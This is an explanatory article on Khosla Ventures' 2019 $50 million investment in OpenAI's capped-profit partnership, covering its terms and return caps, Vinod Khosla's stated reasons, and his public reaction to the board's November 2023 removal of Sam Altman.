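# Khosla Ventures' 2019 investment in OpenAI LP

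## What was OpenAI LP, and what did Khosla Ventures get for $50 million?

In 2019 Khosla Ventures, a Californian venture capital firm, put $50 million into OpenAI LP, a new company through which the artificial intelligence laboratory OpenAI had begun to raise money from outside investors. No venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI before. The laboratory had around 100 employees and sold no product, and it would not release ChatGPT, the chatbot that made it famous, for more than three years. OpenAI LP was also an unusual investment because it was what OpenAI called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn only up to a fixed limit, and any profits beyond that would go to the charity that controlled the company.

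Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, started Khosla Ventures in 2004. A venture capital firm raises money from institutions and wealthy people, buys stakes in young companies, and passes most of the gain to its own investors when it sells those stakes. Many of the companies return little or nothing, so the firm relies on a handful that return many times their cost to make up for the losses. A limit on returns reduces the gains from those few successes.

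### Why a charity wanted investors

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., which OpenAI later called "OpenAI Nonprofit" to distinguish it from OpenAI LP. Its goal was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as people can. AI systems at the time could each do only one thing. A nonprofit has no owners and cannot distribute profits, so it cannot sell investors a stake and depends on donations.

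By 2017 the founders had come to think that AGI would need more capital than they could raise in donations, according to FindLaw's copy of *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported that the computing for one project, a set of programs that played the video game Dota 2, had cost an estimated several million dollars. OpenAI had also paid Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million in 2016. Its corporate rivals often belonged to companies with large cloud computing businesses and did not pay market rates for server time.

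The nonprofit's income was small by comparison. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the annual tax filing for American charities, reports contributions of $33.6 million for 2019 and $2.7 million for 2020. When OpenAI (2019) announced the new company on 11 March 2019, it wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. It said it had designed a new legal structure because it knew of no existing one that would let it raise that much and still serve its mission.

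### The structure announced on 11 March 2019

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, an ordinary legal form in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners put in money or work, share in the profits, and have no say in management. Venture capital funds commonly take this form, with the firm in charge and its investors as the limited partners. In OpenAI LP, Khosla Ventures was instead a limited partner, alongside the other investors and the employees who held a financial interest.

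The nonprofit ran OpenAI LP. In its announcement, OpenAI called OpenAI Nonprofit the general partner. According to the tax return, the nonprofit controlled OpenAI GP LLC, which in turn controlled OpenAI LP. Either way, the nonprofit's board had the final say over the partnership.

The board was to use this control to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the statement of principles that OpenAI had published in 2018. This was the partnership's primary legal duty, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that it came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." OpenAI put a notice in a big purple box at the top of the paperwork so that nobody would miss it. In a draft of the announcement, which Altman sent to Musk on 6 March, OpenAI wrote more bluntly that it had organized the company so that investors understood that they "should never expect a profit."

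OpenAI did not release the partnership agreement in 2019, but its tax return gives some independent support for this description. In the return, OpenAI said that it had required the agreement to put the charity's purposes ahead of maximizing profits for the other participants, and that contracts between the partnership and the nonprofit had to be at arm's length or better for the nonprofit. An officer signed the return under penalty of perjury, so it is stronger evidence than a blog post, but it is still OpenAI's own summary of the agreement and does not give the wording.

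Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at any one time, which meant at most three of the eight directors OpenAI listed in March 2019. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of limited partners might conflict with the mission, which OpenAI said included decisions about payouts. Khosla Ventures therefore could not vote itself a payout.

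None of the eight directors came from Khosla Ventures. One was Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, whose charitable foundation was the other investor that OpenAI named. OpenAI did not explain whether the foundation's investment counted as a financial stake of Hoffman's own, which would have kept him out of votes on payouts.

OpenAI said in the announcement that it planned to work only on new technology for the time being, with no commercial products, and hoped to settle how to make a return "only once we've created safe AGI." It was willing to merge with another organization that shared its values to avoid a competitive race, even if that left investors with less or with nothing. It also warned that it might change how it implemented the structure as the world changed. Investors were therefore buying a claim on profits that might never exist, and the people in control had no duty to produce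 them.

Still, the claim was on the part of OpenAI where the work took place. An OpenAI representative later testified that after forming the partnership, OpenAI moved into it "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. The staff also moved to the partnership.

### The reported terms

The price is less well documented than the structure. OpenAI did not disclose the amount when it named Khosla Ventures as an investor, and the firm's contract does not appear to be public. The figures come from Khosla and from journalists, and the earliest of those reports appeared more than four years after the deal.

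On 1 December 2023, at a startup competition in San Francisco, Vinod Khosla said his firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, twice as much as any other initial investment he had made in 40 years (Mathews, 2023, *Vinod Khosla details how much his venture firm had on the line*). He added that OpenAI's governance was so unusual that the company had been "almost impossible to diligence", or vet before investing. The same day, The Information, a technology news site, put the firm's 2019 stake at 5%.

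The valuation appeared later, in *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026). The article, published on 13 March 2026 and based on an interview with Khosla, gave the terms as $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) repeated both numbers on 28 April.

These figures are consistent, since $50 million is 5% of $1 billion, but they may not be independent, because a reporter who knew the investment and the valuation could have calculated the percentage. The reports support only a stake of about 5%, because the exact share depends on whether the $1 billion included the new money. If it did, the stake was 5%. If the partners had valued OpenAI at $1 billion before the investment, Khosla Ventures' $50 million alone would lower its share to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%, and the other investors' money would lower it further.

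OpenAI's announcement lists Khosla Ventures among the investors in OpenAI LP, although Lazarus describes the $50 million as going into what was then a nonprofit. The nonprofit's tax return supports the announcement, since its contributions for all of 2019 came to less than $50 million. Khosla Ventures must have committed to the investment by 11 March 2019, because OpenAI was already naming the firm that day. Accounts that say it decided after the announcement are therefore mistaken, though the money itself may have moved later in the year.

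Little is public about the rest of the first round, OpenAI's initial sale of interests to outsiders. OpenAI named Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation "among others" and gave no total. Four months later, Kahn could add only that Microsoft, which had just invested, was not part of the round.

### What a cap of 100 times allows

OpenAI capped the returns of its first-round investors at 100 times their investment, so Khosla Ventures could receive at most $5 billion on its $50 million.

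That figure is an inference, because OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it negotiated the cap in advance with each limited partner. Everyone in the first round probably agreed to 100x, but Khosla Ventures' contract could contain a different number or further conditions. The discussion below uses 100x.

If someone bought the whole of OpenAI LP for a price *V* and the holders divided the money by percentage, an ordinary 5% stake would receive 0.05 × *V*. Khosla Ventures' capped stake would receive the same amount, up to $5 billion. It would reach that limit when *V* was $100 billion, a hundred times the 2019 valuation, and Khosla Ventures would gain nothing from further growth.

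In practice, a 5% stake rarely stays at 5%. When a company issues new interests to later investors or staff, each earlier holder's percentage falls. Investors call this dilution. It doesn't change the $5 billion cap, which depends on the sum invested, but OpenAI has to be worth more before the holder reaches it. If new issues had halved the stake to 2.5%, the holder would reach the cap when OpenAI was worth $200 billion.

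| Value of OpenAI LP | Ordinary 5% stake | Capped 5% stake | Capped stake after dilution to 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $500 million |
| $100 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $200 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

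The table doesn't account for how long payouts take. OpenAI mentioned no deadline for them and no adjustment for inflation, and a fixed sum is worth less the later it arrives. A hundredfold return is growth of about 58% a year over 10 years, but about 26% a year over 20, which is still excellent but plausible for the best investment in a venture portfolio.

### Microsoft's terms and the $250 billion total

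OpenAI had written that it expected lower multiples in later rounds as it made progress. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI LP. Kahn reported that OpenAI declined at the time to disclose Microsoft's cap, which became public years later in Musk's lawsuit. According to FindLaw's copy of the ruling, Microsoft received a convertible limited partnership interest with rights to profits of up to $20 billion.

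Microsoft's return was capped at 20 times its investment, a fifth of the first round's multiple, only four months after the announcement. In dollars, though, it could take out four times as much as Khosla Ventures. Microsoft also got terms that OpenAI never mentioned in connection with Khosla Ventures. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and received an exclusive one-year license to commercialize one of OpenAI's models. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft was also entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet taken it.

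In the lawsuit, an OpenAI representative also testified that the partnership's total profit cap was "north of $250 billion". The court explained that the partnership had to pay the capped holders this full sum before it shared any residual returns with the nonprofit. OpenAI had told the public in 2019 that the residual would go to the nonprofit, but not how large the claims ahead of the nonprofit were.

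The court did not break down the $250 billion, and the known amounts add up to far less. Khosla Ventures' $5 billion is 2% of the total, and Microsoft's $20 billion is 8%, if the total includes Microsoft. Even if every interest in a company worth $1 billion had been capped at 100 times its value, the caps would total only $100 billion, or $120 billion with Microsoft. The rest presumably belonged to employees, whose returns OpenAI also capped at levels it did not publish, or to interests it had not yet issued. This is a guess, because the testimony as the court reported it does not settle the question.

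Khosla Ventures reaches its cap at a value of $100 billion. Its share of any further gains goes first to partners who have not yet reached their caps, and only then to the nonprofit. If the partners' caps total exactly $250 billion, and lifetime profits are used in place of a sale price, the nonprofit would receive nothing from profits of $200 billion. It would receive $50 billion, or a sixth, of $300 billion, three quarters of $1 trillion, and 97.5% of $10 trillion.

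### Whether the cap would ever bind

The cap in the 2019 announcement, 100 times the investment, was arguably too high to be much of a limit, because venture investments rarely return that much. Below the cap, Khosla Ventures would collect the same amount as an ordinary shareholder with the same percentage. OpenAI could therefore call itself "capped" even if the cap never reduced an investor's return.

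OpenAI answered that the multiple was "commensurate with the risks in front of us." Suppose that an investor either reaches the cap or loses everything. With a cap of 100 times the investment, the investor breaks even on average if the chance of reaching the cap is 1%. With a cap of 20, as Microsoft had, the chance must be 5%, and with a cap of 10 it must be 10%. An investor who wanted to triple the money on average would need three times these odds. A chance of a few percent was a plausible estimate in early 2019 for a laboratory with no product, no plan for revenue and a written refusal to put profit first, and a much lower cap might have driven venture investors away. But OpenAI published no estimate, so outsiders cannot check whether the risk required a cap of 100 or the first investors were simply able to get it.

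OpenAI's second answer was that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. It told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap. On that view, it hardly matters that the cap seldom limits returns, because it does so in the one case OpenAI designed it for. If AGI brought in $10 trillion, a few hundred billion for the backers would be a small share.

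This holds only if success means AGI on that scale. OpenAI could also have become a very successful software company, with lifetime profits of $100 billion or $200 billion. Its investors would then have made as much as 100 times their money, and the nonprofit would have received no residual, because it would be paid only after more than $250 billion of other claims.

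## Why did Vinod Khosla invest?

Khosla has explained the investment many times, but nearly all his explanations date from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. He says he expected AI to transform the economy, wanted another Western laboratory besides Google, and trusted Altman. He got the chance to invest because OpenAI had fallen out with Musk, who had supplied most of its cash.

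### The break with Musk

In 2017 the founders agreed that donations would not pay for AGI but disagreed about the alternative. According to FindLaw's copy of the ruling, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever appeared to favor a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow." On 20 September Musk told the others either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

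OpenAI wrote in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), published during the lawsuit, that the talks failed because Musk demanded full control of a for-profit OpenAI and said he deserved a majority of the equity. In October he asked for two more board seats and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, but they never agreed. Musk then argued for merging OpenAI into Tesla.

According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 but expected to need $10 billion eventually, and Musk predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw that figure. In January 2018 the founders considered raising the $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency. Musk backed the idea, then rejected it. He resigned from the board on 20 February.

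In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. On 31 August he sent Musk a draft term sheet (a summary of proposed investment terms) for OpenAI LP, but Musk did not respond.

Khosla said in *Vinod Khosla's Warning for India's IT Industry* (2026), an interview with Mukesh Bansal, that his firm committed in 2018 and closed the deal in early 2019. He did not give a month, so he may have agreed before or after Altman drew up the August term sheet. A commitment in 2018 would explain why Khosla keeps calling OpenAI a nonprofit when he describes the deal, since OpenAI did not announce OpenAI LP until March 2019.

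### Whether Musk held the team "hostage"

Khosla blames Musk for the shortage of money. In Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), published about seven weeks before Musk's lawsuit went to trial, he said Musk had committed $1 billion to OpenAI and then reneged because he wanted control. Khosla said Musk was in effect holding the team "hostage" and Altman had no other source of money. He also said that he "wasn't privy" to the disputes before his firm invested and that his account deserved "a grain of salt."

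The court record supports some of this. Musk did use his money as leverage, and he had plenty of leverage. Brockman recorded him saying that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash contributions. Control was also an issue. In September 2017, Brockman wrote privately that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics."

But Musk's email told the others that they were free to leave, which seems inconsistent with calling them hostages. He also kept giving OpenAI money after he resigned from the board. The court put his total donations at about $38 million, including just under $10 million for office rent that he gave after resigning. The court did not mention a $1 billion pledge when it described those donations.

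Brockman's notes also show that the team was ambitious and had some power of its own. He asked himself "what will take me to $1B?" and wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions." He wrote of the dispute with Musk that "right now we have this great position of power" and that "the true answer is that we want him out." He expected Musk to say, correctly, that the others had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company.

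OpenAI answered that Musk had quoted the notes selectively, and it published longer extracts. In one, from a September 2017 call, Musk discusses how to turn the nonprofit into "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and a corporation. Both sides were evidently open to a for-profit company that autumn, and much of the quarrel was over who would run it.

Khosla's claim that there was no other money is an exaggeration. Hoffman's foundation invested in the same round, and Microsoft had known of Altman's plans for a commercial venture since March 2018. Khosla is also not a neutral witness, since his firm owned part of the company Musk was suing. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *'He wanted to be CEO'* that Khosla's account matched the defense OpenAI was about to present.

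### The reasons Khosla gives

Khosla's most consistent explanation is that AI would matter enormously if it worked. According to Mathews, he told the audience at a startup competition in December 2023 that he had invested because he was convinced AI would transform everything. A year later, in Joaquin (2024), *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*, he said he had expected an "inflection point" in what AI could do but had no idea when it would come. He had figured that if the technology made a profit, "then somehow we'd make a return."

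Khosla's accounts of how timing affected his decision don't quite agree. Benzinga's *Vinod Khosla Recalls Betting On OpenAI After Elon Musk Backed Off Funding* (2025) summarizes a podcast in which he said that the rate of progress and the number of talented people entering the field had convinced him that "the moment for AI was soon." In June 2026 he told Bansal that it had not mattered whether AI took two years or ten.

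Khosla described the financial logic in Albergotti (2023), *Vinod Khosla on how AI will 'free humanity'*. An investor can lose only the money they put in, while success could bring a huge gain, so "the probability of success almost doesn't matter." This standard venture argument fits OpenAI LP badly because the cap on returns limited the gain, so the odds did matter.

Khosla had reason to know how much such a cap could cost an investor. At his previous firm, Kleiner Perkins, he had backed the internet equipment maker Juniper Networks, and Benzinga reports that a $3 million investment returned $7 billion. A cap of 100 times would have reduced that to $300 million, about 4% as much. He accepted such a cap at OpenAI, which suggests that he thought 100 times was enough or that he had motives besides the return.

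One such motive was competition with China. Khosla told Fortune in March 2026 that Google had good AI, but the Chinese company Baidu had opened an office near Google in Silicon Valley and was overpaying to hire Google's best people. He thought there "needed to be another AI effort in the West." He had made a similar argument three years earlier, when he told Albergotti that AI was going to become expensive, that Google and the Chinese could afford it, and that he had always seen it as "a huge geopolitical issue."

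Lichtenberg concluded that Khosla's reasoning was "less financial than geopolitical." Khosla did not rank his reasons that way, and in the same interview he also said he was betting on the consequences of success. The small number of laboratories also mattered commercially. When Bansal asked how he had chosen OpenAI, Khosla said he had thought the team was very good, but also that there had been few laboratories to choose from. He named Google, OpenAI and "Baidu maybe."

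The third reason was Altman. Khosla said on the 2025 podcast that when Altman called him after Musk backed off, he thought of OpenAI, "We have the right team." In 2026 he praised Altman's values and said that, as far as he knew, Altman still owned no equity in OpenAI. The two men were already close. In a testimonial on Khosla Ventures' website, Altman writes that for years they have had dinner every couple of months, "something no other investor has done with me." Around the time of the deal, on 9 January 2019, Altman also interviewed Khosla for the How to Build the Future podcast episode *Vinod Khosla and Sam Altman* (2019). Trust in Altman was a sound reason to invest only if he stayed in charge, and that was up to the nonprofit's board.

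### The apology letter

When Khosla made his largest initial investment, in OpenAI, he sent Khosla Ventures' own investors a letter of apology, which he says he has done only once in the firm's 20 years. "We didn't ask for permission," he told Joaquin. Investors in a venture fund normally leave the choice of companies to the firm.

The letter would be the best evidence of what he thought at the time, but he has only described it in interviews. In 2024 he recalled writing that the investment was large and high-risk, and that it "makes no sense, but we're going to make it anyway." In March 2026 he said he had admitted in it how "foolhardy" the investment looked. Three months later he quoted his description of OpenAI as a nonprofit with no product plans or business plan, and joked that he should post the letter on Twitter.

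These versions differ in wording and detail, as recollections often do, but they agree on the main point. The last is also consistent with OpenAI's March 2019 announcement. In Albergotti (2024), *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*, Khosla recalled that other people had called his bets on OpenAI, nuclear fusion and a public transit system "totally ridiculous and irresponsible investing."

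That list suggests that the size of the check was more unusual for Khosla than the kind of risk. Around the same time, he backed a company developing hypersonic aircraft. He told Bansal that his firm never uses spreadsheets to project rates of return, because nobody can forecast how such companies will do. An investment that was "almost impossible to diligence" would therefore have troubled his firm less than it would have troubled a firm that relied on forecasts.

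### What he was saying before the bet paid off

Khosla was interested in AI years before the deal. In January 2012 he began a series of blog posts asking whether the world would still need doctors and teachers, and in 2014 he wrote about the jobs that AI might eliminate. These essays make it plausible that he expected AI to be important, but he wrote them before OpenAI existed.

Khosla was worried about China's work on AI before he invested. His essay *AI: Scary for the Right Reasons* dates from around 2017, since it describes that year's Equifax data breach as recent. In it, he argued that governments and criminals would use AI for cyberattacks, propaganda and economic warfare long before it became uncontrollable. He singled out China's spending on AI and its accumulation of expertise as "a major concern," and mentioned that Baidu had hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, to lead its AI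 work.

However, he did not call for another Western laboratory. He named Google, Facebook and universities as the major Western developers, a longer list than the one he gives now. His tentative proposals included limiting investment from outside NATO in American AI companies and having governments fund AI for national security. The essay mentions OpenAI only when Khosla imagines someone training an AI agent on a tool like OpenAI's Universe, a platform on which AI systems learned to use websites, and then flooding the internet with intelligent trolls.

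The closest public record after the deal is Khosla and Altman's *A Glimpse into the Future* (2019), a conversation dated 21 May. Khosla Ventures describes it as a discussion of OpenAI's ambition to build an intelligence "smarter and more capable than humans" and of the difference between AI and AGI. Khosla was therefore publicly associating himself with OpenAI's most ambitious goal ten weeks after the announcement, when the company still had no product. But the description does not mention China, Google or his reasons for investing.

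### Safety, China and open models

In March 2019 OpenAI called its investors "mission-aligned." Khosla Ventures now describes its investment thesis as backing the company best placed to build "beneficial, human-aligned intelligence." That description appears beside a figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, which suggests it was written years after the investment, so it is poor evidence of what the firm thought in 2019. Vinod Khosla did not mention a wish for safer AI when he explained the investment to Fortune, Joaquin or Albergotti.

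Khosla shared some of OpenAI's concerns. In its announcement, OpenAI warned that malicious people could subvert AI systems and that the economy could grow out of control without improving lives. Khosla had written about both kinds of harm. OpenAI also warned that machines could pursue goals their operators had specified badly. Khosla considered that danger remote. In December 2023 he called China a risk "orders of magnitude" higher than "sentient AI killing us" (Fortune, 2023).

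Khosla's views on competition were harder to reconcile with OpenAI's mission. If OpenAI had acted on its offer to merge with a like-minded rival and chosen Google, the merger would have eliminated the second Western laboratory that Khosla says he wanted. He speaks of AI as a race the United States must win and describes a "techno-economic war with China" (Gordon, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*).

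He also came to oppose releasing the weights of the strongest models. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run and modify it. By late 2024 he was lobbying for a ban limited to state-of-the-art models, and he told Joaquin that publishing them was like "open-sourcing the Manhattan Project." According to the court, OpenAI's founders had planned to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit," so Khosla disagreed with the original mission on this point.

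A ban would also have helped his investment, because free models compete with OpenAI's. Self-interest cannot be the whole explanation, since in the essay from around 2017, before he invested, he had complained about Western companies publishing their research. But he doubted then that society would give up "open progress" to keep up with other countries, and he called for a ban only after he had a stake in OpenAI.

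In the same essay, he had predicted that technology would flow one way, from the United States to countries that did not share their own. Gordon reported that by March 2026 Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were releasing open models that approached the best American ones, and that Airbnb was running its customer service chatbot on a model from China's Alibaba.

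## What did Khosla do when the board dismissed Sam Altman?

Khosla had invested in OpenAI partly because he trusted Altman. When the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023, Khosla attacked the directors in public and promised to back Altman wherever he went. Khosla had no vote on the board's decision. Altman returned within five days, mainly because OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them.

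### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI Nonprofit announced that Altman was leaving as chief executive and as a director. The board said, without giving examples, that a review had concluded he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board," which made it harder for the board to do its job (OpenAI, 2023).

The four remaining directors were Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company a few hours later.

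Altman spent the weekend trying to negotiate his return, without success. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Just before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory.

Shontell (2023) reported in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that by Monday morning more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. By the evening nearly all had signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

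The board decided to rehire Altman on 21 November, and Nadella welcomed the changes to the board the next day. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board.

### What Khosla and his firm did

Khosla took Altman's side within two days. IANS's *Sam Altman is once in a generation CEO* dates Khosla's first posts on X to Sunday 19 November. In the posts, as quoted by NDTV, he wrote that Khosla Ventures wanted Altman back at OpenAI but "will back him in whatever he does next." The promise put some pressure on the board, since a rival company under Altman would have drawn staff away from OpenAI, though it would also have damaged Khosla Ventures' own stake.

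*Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) cites a New York Times report that Altman and Brockman were already pitching a new company to investors that weekend. The Times relied on anonymous sources, and Oreskovic's summary doesn't connect Khosla Ventures to the pitch. Khosla had publicly promised support, which is not the same as offering money. Microsoft's announcement then left him with no new company to fund.

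On Monday Khosla questioned whether the firing was lawful, asking in a post whether the board meeting was "even legal" and "noticed properly," meaning whether the directors had received proper notice. The post is reproduced in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023). Khosla was apparently replying to Sutskever, who had expressed regret, since he wished "the rest of the board" would do the same. He also wrote that it was time to "forgive, forget and move on." Hetzner presents that line as Khosla's response to the settlement, but the post is dated 20 November, before Altman was reinstated.

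The reports of a planned lawsuit are much vaguer. Forbes reported on Saturday that investors planned to join Microsoft in threatening lawsuits and withholding computing power. On Monday, Reuters reported that some investors were taking legal advice (Tong, Hu and Godoy, *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing*). The same day, *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) cited two people who said several firms were still exploring a suit.

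None of these accounts identifies Khosla Ventures as one of the firms. Mathews lists it only among the investors whose stakes were in danger. Shontell added that she understood that a venture firm had helped draft the employees' letter, but she did not name it.

### The article in The Information

Khosla made his case at length on 20 November in an opinion article for The Information, "OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence." The site disclosed that his firm was an investor in OpenAI.

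Khosla began by claiming that "the wrong boards can damage companies." He wrote that fancy titles can give people a false sense that they understand how entrepreneurs innovate, and gave a job title at Toner's research center as his example. This criticism described the board as a whole poorly, since D'Angelo had founded Quora and been Facebook's first chief technology officer, McCauley was an entrepreneur, and Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI.

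Khosla then blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members prioritize preventing AI from wiping out humanity. Khosla thought the directors' fear of that outcome could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child.

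The harm from delay depended on what happened to the staff. If they had all moved to Microsoft, as most were threatening to do, much of the work would have continued there, and OpenAI's investors would have lost more than future patients and students would. Khosla's case was stronger if the team scattered. Jason Schloetzer, a corporate governance specialist at Georgetown, told Hetzner that splitting up OpenAI's talent would slow innovation.

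Khosla's last argument was that founders should lead their companies. He admitted that abuse happens, but thought that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones." That is a sensible rule for a venture investor, because one good founder's success can make up for several bad founders. OpenAI's directors were responsible for only one company and had to decide whether its chief executive was trustworthy, which they could not judge from the average founder's record. The rule also could not settle the dispute, because Sutskever, another founder, had sided against Altman.

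### How small he thinks the existential risk is

Khosla's argument about delay depends on AI being very unlikely to destroy humanity. In the longer extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of AI*, he calls the chance "minuscule" and says AI would multiply expertise as the steam engine multiplied human muscle power. He considers the risk of sentient AI destroying the world "vanishingly small," like that of an asteroid strike, and biological warfare a medium risk. The large risks, in his view, are a technologically superior China, cyberwar, and AI that manipulates voters.

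Three weeks later Khosla told a conference that the risk from sentient AI was "not worthy of a conversation," Fortune (2023) reported. His view had changed little by May 2025, when he again compared AI to the steam engine in slides for his firm's summit and listed sentient AI beside asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons.

But he has not been consistent about the size of the risk. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Investor Vinod Khosla Says China Is More Likely To Kill Us* quotes him complaining that people dwell on "this one percent probability of something bad happening." If he meant human extinction, 1% is far higher than the chance of a fatal asteroid in any given century. Among about eight billion people, it means an expected loss of 80 million lives, which is surely worth discussing. He may have meant some lesser harm, or used the number loosely.

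Khosla's ranking of AI risks also left the board plenty to supervise, because he counted persuasive AI among the large risks and OpenAI made the best-known chatbot in the world. Directors who cared only about the dangers he took seriously would still have needed a chief executive who kept them informed.

### The complaint he did not answer

In the extracts, Khosla argues against a fear of existential risk. He does not mention the board's stated complaint, which was about Altman's candor.

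This was a common guess at the time, encouraged by how little the directors had explained, but there was already public evidence against it. On Saturday, two days before the article appeared, Axios reported a memo in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff that the firing had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Lightcap attributed it to a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board, as Oreskovic relates.

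Toner did not explain herself at length until May 2024, when she accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in an interview covered by Fortune (2024). She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company without telling the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. If so, his ownership was relevant to the rule that kept directors with financial stakes out of some votes.

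By then the law firm WilmerHale, hired by the new board, had finished an outside review. It had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the directors' original statement "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons. It also found that they dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

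WilmerHale also criticized the directors for acting in a hurry, without a full inquiry, advance notice to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." This partly answers Khosla's question about legality, although the summary does not cover whether the meeting had been properly called.

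The review is limited as evidence because Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and because OpenAI released only the summary, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted. They had little reason to flatter the old directors, so the review's findings in those directors' favor are more convincing than its others.

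When Musk's lawsuit went to trial in 2026, witnesses gave similar reasons under oath. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026)). Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he had later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)).

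Altman denied it. He called himself honest and trustworthy, spoke of "misunderstandings," and said "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Safety played some part in the directors' thinking. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. On her account, the board needed reliable information partly because the technology was dangerous. Khosla's article could have persuaded a director that the danger was small, but it gave no reason to tolerate a chief executive who misled the board.

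### Why he had no vote, and how much he mattered

Venture investors usually get board seats or voting rights in the companies they back, but Khosla Ventures, as a limited partner, had neither. It also could not easily sue. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit, so there was nobody "in the seat of an injured investor," as the law professor Minor Myers told Tong and colleagues. Another law professor, Paul Weitzel, thought investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, since the law lets boards make bad business decisions and "fire visionary founders."

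Khosla could therefore only try persuasion, which seems to have achieved little. The board appointed Shear even though Khosla had declared his support for Altman and investors had reportedly pressed it over the weekend. The situation changed on Monday, when nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. Hetzner credits Nadella's offer to hire any of them who wanted a job with forcing the board to act. Employees could quit, and Microsoft could hire them and also supplied OpenAI's computing power. Khosla Ventures could not threaten to withhold its $50 million, because OpenAI already had it.

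Microsoft also took part in the settlement. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that on 21 November Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. He proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella later testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Still, the new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer. In the message OpenAI published announcing his return, Altman thanked four Microsoft executives by first name and did not mention Khosla.

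Khosla may have helped in private, by encouraging Altman or calling directors. On the public evidence, however, Altman would probably have returned without him.

### "I probably should have worried about it"

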